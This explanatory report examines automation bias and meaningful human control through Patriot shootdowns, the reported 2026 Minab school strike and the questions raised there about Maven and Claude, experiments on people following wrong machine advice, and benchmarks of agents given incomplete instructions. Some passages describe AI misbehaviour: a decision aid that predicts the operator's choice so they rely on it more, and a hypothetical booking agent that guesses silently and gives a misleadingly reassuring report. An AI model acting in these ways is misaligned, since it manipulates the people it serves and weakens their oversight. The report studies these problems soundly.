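In either version, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than the operators thought, because both used the same kind of radar and the same rules. If each battery misclassified one track in 1,000 and their errors were independent, both would misclassify the same aircraft once in a million tracks. If the same cause produced both errors, the rate could be close to one in 1,000.

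The standby switch failed for another reason. The tactical director could use it to stop a launch only by knowing which mode the batteries were in.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile can arrive before a crew has time to ask. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, so the rule was never tested against one.

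### Rare threats and common false alarms

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was assigned to protect, and none caused damage. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. About 60 Patriot units were watching, so they may have had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.

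An invented example shows what this imbalance does to an accurate classifier. Suppose that the software examines 40,000 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy missiles. It recognises every missile and mistakes only one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, so it raises 10 correct alarms and 40 false ones. The share of false alarms is

40 ÷ (40 + 10) = 80 per cent

even though the software labels 99.9 per cent of the objects correctly. In a heavy attack with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly aircraft, the same software would raise one false alarm for every 1,000 correct ones. A crew would be right to fire at once in the heavy attack and wrong to do so when threats are rare, though the screen would look the same.

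An independent check helps greatly. If nine in ten friendly aircraft answer an IFF query, and the software did not use the answers when it raised the alarms, the query clears 36 of the 40 false alarms. That leaves 14 alarms, of which four, or 29 per cent, are false. If the software had already used the missing answers to raise the alarms, repeating the query would clear none of them.

The board found that the encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. The board also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, and recommended giving operators more control.

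Hawley traces the mismatch to Safeguard, an earlier defense against nuclear missiles, from which Patriot's automatic mode was adapted. Safeguard worked at the edge of space, where little else could be mistaken for a missile. Patriot's first users had instructions not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, then reduced crews' training and experience.

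Giving operators more control helps only if they are able to use it. The general in charge of Army air defence described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can stay alert for that long and then understand the situation in time. By 2017 the Army was teaching crews to question Patriot's labels, but it had not lengthened training much. Similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

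### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives the group's count of 157 identified dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

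The school shared a compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in 2013, according to satellite images described in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2016, a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance.

The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official. Associated Press (2026) later reported, after its own reconstruction, that at least one US missile had hit the school. As of July, the US government had not directly accepted blame.

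The Pentagon's formal investigation began in March. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported on 13 July that members of Congress wanted the results. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Explanations of why the strike happened therefore depend mostly on what officials and other sources have told reporters.

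### What sources told reporters

The most consistent claim is that the United States used old intelligence. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They thought the compound had probably been on a target list built up over decades, and that analysts had either missed the changes in satellite images and the public information about the school or failed to add this information to the database. Reviewers normally recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but they would have had little reason to doubt this one unless they compared old images with new.

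The New Arab reports that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly warned that intelligence needed rechecking, and that senior officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency". One source said a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database. If that is right, the US military had the missing information but did not get it to the people who needed it.

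An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the Minab strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts. This account comes from Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter openly hostile to the US administration, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation into the review. The newsletter's headline makes AI sound like a more complete explanation than the review did.

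Albergotti's sources seem to contradict the review, but both could be right, because people can rely too much on software even when it makes no mistake. Staff might, for example, have assumed that if a target was in the system, somebody had checked it recently. This is only a guess, because no public account explains what form the over-reliance took.

### The software's part

Suspicion has fallen mainly on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets in Iran. Their statement covers the campaign as a whole and does not establish that Maven suggested or ranked the compound in Minab.

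Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That can be true even if people relied on the software too much, because a program that displays an old record exactly as somebody entered it has not malfunctioned. But the program's designers decide whether the record's age is easy to see and whether a user can proceed without checking it. It is also unclear from the reports whether the bypassed warnings appeared in Maven or in another program.

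Even less is known about the role of Anthropic's Claude, which worked with Maven at the time. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. According to The New York Times, investigators examined whether AI models had contributed to the error. Nobody has said publicly whether Claude processed anything about the school. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

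A language model's summary of the file on the compound could have either hidden or shown how old the intelligence was. An investigator could find out by checking whether a model summarised the file, whether the summary included the dates of the sources and whether a reviewer read it.

### Time, old data and the chance to stop

The entries for Minab in this table rely on the press reports.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 | Minab |
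|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About one minute | Short, with no published figure | A day or more for the last review |
| Data | Live radar, with few links to other units | Live radar, probably with a false track | A record about ten years out of date |
| Who could have stopped it | The battery crew, by waiting | The tactical director, or operators who could abort the missile | Analysts, reviewers and the officials who bypassed warnings |

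The Patriot crews believed that a missile was coming at them, so waiting could have killed them. Postponing the Minab strike might have given up some surprise, but nobody had to decide within a minute, because a school or a base doesn't move.

The hurry at Minab probably came from the number of targets. Newsweek reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If checking one target against new images takes half an hour, 1,000 checks take 500 hours, or a day's work for about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A large military could easily supply that many people, unless it has cut the staff who do this work.

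Base rates may also help explain why people bypassed the warnings. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 records are old enough to trigger a warning, and four of those 400 sites have since changed in a way that matters. Then 99 in 100 warnings lead to a check that finds no important change, and staff may start to treat the warnings as a nuisance.

They should check anyway. In this example, 200 hours of checking would find all four sites, an average of one every 50 hours. When most alarms are false, a Patriot crew has good reason to hesitate, because it responds to an alarm by firing. The response to a warning about old intelligence is only to look again, so a high share of false alarms is a poor reason to ignore it.

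### Meaningful human control

A US official said on 11 March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports. Humans appear to have made the final decision at Minab, but that did not protect the school.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have long argued that a person's approval is not enough. The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and governments and researchers have disagreed about its definition since. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, proposed three elements: people make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, along with the operators' training, allow them to control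 it effectively.

By this standard, none of the three attacks was under adequate control. The crew that shot down the Tornado consciously decided to fire, but with too little information. In the other Patriot shootdown, by Hawley's account, the tactical director did not consciously decide to fire. At Minab, the people who approved the target apparently had time to decide but did not know what the building was.

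*Meaning-less Human Control* studies the Patriot shootdowns alongside three airliners that air defences shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and argues that decades of added automation have left operators with a smaller and less meaningful part in decisions to attack. Hawley, who supports highly automated defences against heavy missile attacks, makes a similar complaint about the US requirement for "positive human control". He says that nobody has clearly defined it and that developers treat it as satisfied by little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

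The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review some supervised weapons that defend against very fast or heavy attacks, and the exemption seems to cover Patriot in automatic mode.

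The directive would have done little to protect the school in Minab. If people chose the target beforehand, as the reports indicate, the weapon was not autonomous under this definition, no matter how much software helped them choose. A rule limiting the age of intelligence would have been more relevant, such as a ban on striking a building near civilians unless someone has compared a recent image of it with older ones.

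The government also wants to set these limits without its suppliers. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons, and the government refused to give them. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

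### When an approver only takes the blame

Requiring a person's approval can make matters worse if that person has no real power to judge. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the person nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure and so protect the system and its builders.

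The F/A-18 case came close to this when an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually announced that it would discipline nobody. That was fairer to the operators, but it also meant that no one further up answered for the training or the software.

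One reply is to keep the approver and provide what the job requires, including the evidence behind a label, time to examine it and authority to refuse. The Defense Science Board recommended something close to this, and it would have helped at Minab, where there was time. It works less well when a missile may be a minute away. Hawley thinks reliably supervising a complex automated system may be too much to expect of people.

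Another reply is that responsibility does not have to rest with the last person to act. Commanders choose the mode, the rules of engagement and the number of targets, while developers choose the criteria and the warnings. If an attack is too fast for anyone to judge each target, whoever switches on the automatic mode should answer for using it where friendly aircraft are flying. When many people share responsibility, each can blame the others, but a written record of who accepted which risk would make that harder.

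The objection is strongest against organisations that never test whether their approvers can catch errors. These organisations could plant errors in exercises, such as a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile or a school still listed as the military base it once was, and count how many the approvers catch. If the approvers catch two out of 20, their approval offers little protection, and commanders who keep relying on it should bear most of the responsibility for the errors that get through.

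## Experiments on when people follow wrong machine advice

Researchers have often mixed wrong machine advice with correct advice to see who notices the errors. The participants have mostly been students, online volunteers and doctors rather than military crews. The experimenters know the correct answer to every question, so they can count how often people abandon it because a machine disagrees.

### Telling the mistakes apart

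Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). For example, a remote assistant might approve a bad route because software suggested it, or a supervisor might overlook a stuck robot because no alert appeared. Many omissions come from complacency, in which people check less than the situation calls for because the machine is usually right.

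Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means ignoring output that is accurate enough to be worth following. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a fair test has to count how often people accept correct output as well as how often they catch errors, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

*A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance* (Heintzman and Williams, 2021) describes the usual sequence of an experiment on when people follow machine advice, using a search-and-rescue mission. The operator chooses a task for a drone or a human searcher, a decision aid suggests one, and the operator keeps the first choice or switches. Recording the first choice lets researchers see what the advice changed.

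| First answer | Advice | If the person switches | If the person keeps the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | A corrected mistake | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | A wrongly abandoned answer | A correct refusal |

Suppose a machine's advice contradicts a person's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and is right about 60 of them. The person switches 65 times. If 45 of the switches correct a mistake and 20 abandon a right answer, the person ends up with 65 right answers instead of 40. If 30 correct a mistake and 35 abandon a right answer, the total falls to 35. The person switches equally often in both cases, so the number of switches is not enough to tell whether they relied on the advice too much.

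Some researchers therefore report two rates. One is the share of mistakes that people correct after right advice, which is 45 out of 60 in the first case. The other is the share of right answers that they keep despite wrong advice, which is 20 out of 40.

This method cannot detect omissions, because the advice always appears. To find those, researchers compare people's work with and without a machine that misses some problems. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one such experiment with ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. On scans where the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent with the AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI misses, so the drop may differ in real screening. Operators like those in Seoul also face this risk, because they receive a task only when a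 robot asks for help and have little chance of noticing one that should have asked.

### Random advice on whether to fire

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested errors of commission in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures of places, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said from memory whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them it could be wrong, but not that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

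In the first experiment, 135 people changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, 423 people changed their identification in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and the corresponding accuracy figures were 65.0 and 41.3 per cent. The robot's appearance made little difference. Even when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box, people changed their answers in 65 per cent of disagreements.

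Participants in the first experiment did not simply obey the robot. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not it disagreed, the percentages imply that they gave up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 70 and 62 per cent, which conflicts with Holbrook and colleagues' report that people there were also less likely to switch when they had been right.

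The participants also had some reason to switch. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, and nobody told them who had been right in earlier rounds. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. That belief made switching reasonable, but they had no evidence for it. A supervisor with new software is in a similar position until they see how it has performed.

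When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident, although random agreement is worthless as evidence.

### Nine countries and a military academy

A larger experiment gave people a task closer to that of an air defence crew. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. Participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still being tested, and its advice was randomly right or wrong.

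People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent probability of switching their answer after AI advice. The probability was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, they counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so these results don't show who is more likely to follow wrong advice.

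In May 2025 researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. On the easier aircraft, where a careful person could see the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

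This is good evidence that results from the general public can overstate how often future officers would follow wrong advice, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, about what guessing would give. The comparison adjusts for this gap, but the groups also differed in ways that are harder to adjust for, and the surveys took place three years apart.

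Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make under-reliance far more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. With five easier rounds per cadet and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. A cadet who was right, received confirmation and kept the answer may therefore have counted as rejecting good advice.

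The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. In this experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. With a real system, switching more often would be sensible if the testing covered similar conditions.

### People and machines together

Experiments with planted errors can make machine help look worse than it is. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 studies of people working with AI. On average, the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

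In October 2026 the same researchers published a larger analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covering 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above about 70 per cent of those working alone. But in the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

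These findings fit the experiments on wrong advice. If an AI is usually right, people who follow it will do better on average even if they miss most of its errors. But they may do worse than the AI because they override some of its correct answers.

These results do not justify always leaving out the weaker partner. The experimenters could see afterwards which partner had done better, but a supervisor may not know whether the software works well in muddy water. The analysis also found larger gains where people and AI handled separate parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it supports arrangements such as the underground one, where robots searched and a person checked what they found.

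### Shared error

The value of a person's check depends on what evidence they have. Suppose a model labels 1,000 pictures from robots and gets 10 per cent wrong, which is 100 errors. A reviewer with separate evidence, such as a report from somebody at the scene, catches 60 per cent of the errors, leaving 40, an error rate of 4 per cent. A reviewer who has only the same pictures as the model catches 10 per cent of the errors, leaving 90, an error rate of 9 per cent.

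Even a second reviewer who is just as skilled and careful will make the same error as the model if fog hides a person in the picture, because both depend on the same camera.

Adding reviewers does not solve this by itself, because the benefit depends on what information they have. If the first person has an independent source and leaves 40 errors, a second person with another independent source who catches 60 per cent of those would leave 16. If both people look at the same foggy picture, the second may catch the same ten errors as the first, which still leaves 90. An organisation that only counts how many people signed off would rate both arrangements equally.

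Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose the reviewer with separate evidence wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the model's 900 correct labels. That adds 45 errors to the 40 that remain, for an error rate of 8.5 per cent. If the reviewer wrongly overturned more than 60 of the 900, or about 6.7 per cent, the results would be worse than with no review.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found limited room for people to improve on a model by catching its mistakes. They collected answers from more than 420 people to questions that included long documents and attempts at deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 68.9 per cent of the questions right, and the participants' majority answers were right on 49.9 per cent. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 per cent.

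Somebody who always knew which answer to pick could therefore have reached about 78 per cent. Choosing between the answers by stated confidence reached 69.3 per cent, barely better than the model alone. Many of the shared mistakes probably came from hard questions, but a reviewer who finds the same questions hard cannot correct them.

Using a different model as the reviewer may not help either. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the data for their 2026 analysis with AI agents and audited the work with an agent from another model family, but they acknowledge that different families may make similar errors.

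A machine's agreement is even weaker evidence that a person is right if it comes from predicting what the person wants. The decision aid that Heintzman and Williams designed sometimes suggests the task it expects the operator to choose, so that the operator will rely on it more later. They tested it only on simulated operators. Real operators who asked for a second opinion could get their own back and be falsely reassured by it, as people were by Holbrook and colleagues' random robot.

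### Remedies that leave the evidence unchanged

Developers who show a model's confidence have to check that the figures are calibrated, because overconfident figures can make wrong answers more persuasive. Xu and colleagues tested a model whose confidence had much the same distribution for right and wrong answers, so the confidence figures gave people little help in deciding which answers to check.

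Explanations have had mixed results. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues asked 57 people with some experience of AI to review 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 and wrong about six. One group saw only the software's verdicts, another could explore the reasons on a dashboard, and a third could ask a chatbot about them. The researchers recorded people's decisions before and after they used these tools.

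| Result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Mistakes corrected after right advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right answers kept despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved accuracy but made people much worse at resisting wrong advice. The chatbot group scored barely above the 70 per cent that someone would have got by accepting every verdict. The last row rests on at most six alerts per person, so its exact figures are uncertain, but the differences were large. The alerts also included deliberately misleading confidence figures, so the experiment does not show how people would have done with calibrated ones.

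The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. The drone experiment suggests how this can happen even if explanations increase over-reliance, because the benefit of following right advice more often can outweigh the harm of following wrong advice more often. That trade-off is acceptable when mistakes are minor and equally harmful, but it could be terrible if the wrong advice is to fire at a friendly aircraft.

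Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with solving the whole task. For example, highlighting the part of an image that a detector classified as a helmet lets a supervisor check it directly. A paragraph about why the object is probably a helmet takes time to read and may give the supervisor nothing to verify.

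Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. It cannot be enough by itself, because participants in the simulated drone mission all answered first and still switched to the machine's answer in most disagreements. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much answering first helped.

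Making a judgement before seeing the machine's answer also takes time. In the earlier underground example, checking 72 reports at 20 seconds each took 24 minutes. If the supervisor spent another 20 seconds judging each picture before seeing its label, checking would take 48 minutes of a 60-minute mission. A crew with a minute to respond to a missile could not judge every target first. A reasonable compromise would be to require a first judgement only where a wrong decision could not be undone.

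People may also need practice with machines that fail. If a system makes one error in 1,000 decisions and an operator handles 200 a shift, the operator sees an error about once every five shifts and may not recognise it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Exercises with planted failures could provide this experience, but they would take staff time, and operators who met a failure in every exercise might start to reject good advice.

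The direct evidence that training helps is weak. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained serious errors. The course did not fully protect them from the errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped because every doctor had taken it. A general course also differs from repeated practice at catching one system's typical failures.

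A simpler change is to make corrections easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort. An interface with one button for "approve" and a long form for "reject" therefore encourages approval. Shortening the form takes little work, though organisations may lose details about why someone rejected the advice.

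### Does using AI wear down skill?

People can catch a machine's mistakes only while they can still do the task themselves. The best-known evidence that their skill at the task may fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for growths on a screen, where software can mark suspicious areas.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised by Sánchez, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months after it arrived, the rate was 22.4 per cent in colonoscopies they performed without it. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

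A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find a lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used artificial intelligence in colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

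| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before, but this does not rule out harm. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any loss of skill might be temporary for people who stop using AI. Supervisors of robots are more like the Polish doctors, because they use the software every day and have to manage without it when it suddenly fails.

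AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had AI in their first training later did better on measures of quality. The study included only six doctors, so it is weak evidence about trainees in general. Regular work without the software would be a sensible precaution against losing skill and would show whether skill was falling, but people would lose the software's help on those cases.

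### From the laboratory to trained crews

Many experiments use people with little reason to care about the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs, which included all four that found no bias.

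Experienced people also follow wrong machine advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

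Another experiment found a stronger effect of experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that inexperienced readers rated fewer brain scans as clear when the AI added false marks (23 per cent, down from 63), but that the marks made no difference to very experienced readers. Only nine people took part, so the very experienced readers may have been unusually good.

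The effect of time pressure is also unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that some studies found more reliance on automation when time was short and others found less. A hurried crew therefore may not always accept the machine's advice.

Laboratory experiments also include far more wrong advice than most working systems give. Of the 40 test suggestions that the radiologists saw, 12 were wrong. If 30 per cent of the advice is wrong and people follow half of that wrong advice, they make 15 bad decisions in every 100. If only 1 per cent is wrong, they might check less and follow 80 per cent of the wrong advice, yet make fewer than one bad decision in 100. Experiments can therefore exaggerate how often over-reliance does harm while underestimating how likely people are to miss a particular error.

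People's own accounts are not enough to show whether they follow wrong machine advice, because someone can sincerely distrust machines in general and still change an answer when one disagrees. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, nobody who received a robot's advice on an ethical military decision described following it blindly, and many said they distrusted it.

Most of these experiments test one person with one machine adviser, whereas real crews also have orders, colleagues and workloads set by others. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, even if no operator shows automation bias. An experiment on individuals would not have revealed the problem reported at Minab, where senior officials allegedly bypassed the warnings.

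## Software agents working for people who see only part of the task

A software agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, send messages, use websites and run programs. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies its information and carries out its actions. People can give an agent a task in one sentence, and they may have neither the defined job nor the training that operators of robots and weapons usually have.

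Several people may be involved in one task. Suppose a charity's events manager asks an agent to book a hotel for the keynote speaker. A finance officer has set a limit of £150 a night in a spreadsheet, and an IT administrator has decided which accounts the agent can use. The agent can read the event programme, which lists the talk at 9 a.m. on 14 May. The manager knows from a phone call that the speaker will arrive on 12 May, but nobody has written this down.

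### One missing fact, three behaviours

The agent can ask the manager which nights the speaker needs. If the manager is in a meeting, the answer takes three hours, but the agent then books the right room.

The agent can also guess without telling the manager. Because the talk is at 9 a.m., it assumes the speaker will arrive the evening before, books a cheap, non-refundable room for 13 May and reports "Hotel booked, £128, within budget". The report is accurate, and the manager has no reason to look further. The speaker discovers the mistake on arriving at the hotel on 12 May.

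Or the agent can state an assumption and continue. It books a refundable room for 13 May and tells the manager that it assumed this date because of the early talk, and that cancellation is free until 6 May. The manager sees that the date is wrong and corrects it in a few minutes.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and the available context do not settle which actions the person wants. By this definition, whether the manager's request is underspecified depends on the shared calendar as well as the wording. The same sentence would have been enough if the calendar had contained the speaker's arrival date.

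### Tests with facts removed

Researchers measure the effect of missing information by taking a task that agents can do, removing part of the instructions and running it again. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 48 computer tasks, such as setting the access permissions on a directory. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

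| Unclear or missing | Main effect, compared with complete instructions |
|---|---|
| Goal (what to produce) | Completion fell by 57.2 percentage points |
| Context (which files, sources or tools to use) | Agents processed about 66,600 more tokens (pieces of text) per run, with no gain in success |
| Constraints (what the agent must not do) | Compliance with the rules fell by 73.0 points, but completion by only 2.1 |

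The last row matters most to someone who sees only a summary, because a finished task can look the same whether or not the agent broke a rule. In the permissions task, an agent could set every permission correctly and still fail by opening a prohibited credentials file.

The 73-point fall makes the agents look more careless than they were, because Huang and colleagues judged every run by the complete rules, including ones they had removed from the instructions. They also deliberately supplied tools that broke those rules. A new employee in the same position would break some of the rules too. The fall in completion is similarly misleading because nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as leaving the task unfinished.

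To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness (the software around the model) when given complete instructions. By this estimate, answers would mostly have helped agents complete unfinished work, while most rule violations would have remained. This is probably because an agent without a goal gets stuck and asks, whereas an agent that lacks a rule can carry on without noticing. How often agents asked also varied more between harnesses than between models, so a company could change how often its agent asks by changing only the harness.

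In another experiment, the agents had somebody to ask. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 285 incomplete versions of tasks by removing one or two details. The agents could put questions to a simulated user, a language model that had the missing details. These are the results on tasks that required the agents to choose and use tools, as the percentage of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three attempts:

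| Model | Complete task | One detail removed | The same, with asking | Two details removed | The same, with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |

The scores of 100 arise because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that all three models could solve with complete instructions. Asking questions recovered much of the loss, but not all. GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models asked too few. All three models date from late 2025, so newer ones may be better at asking.

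The simulated user was always available and had the right answer, but a busy manager may be unavailable or not know the answer. Counting only the best of three attempts also makes the agents look better than they are. A programmer can discard two bad attempts at a piece of code, but an agent that finds the right recipient on its third email has already emailed two wrong people.

The two studies differ on whether vague instructions are worse than missing ones. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be particularly harmful because agents confidently picked a file, whereas they sometimes asked a question when the information was missing entirely. In AM-Bench, agents succeeded less often with missing information than with ambiguous information, whether the problem was in the goals, context or constraints. Both findings can be right, since an ambiguous phrase often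 contains a clue to the right answer but also makes it easier for an agent to overlook the gap.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) tested agents that could question a simulated user before writing software. Success often levelled off or fell beyond a certain number of questions, partly because the replies added irrelevant information. A model trained to ask relevant questions that the user could answer matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8 per cent with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

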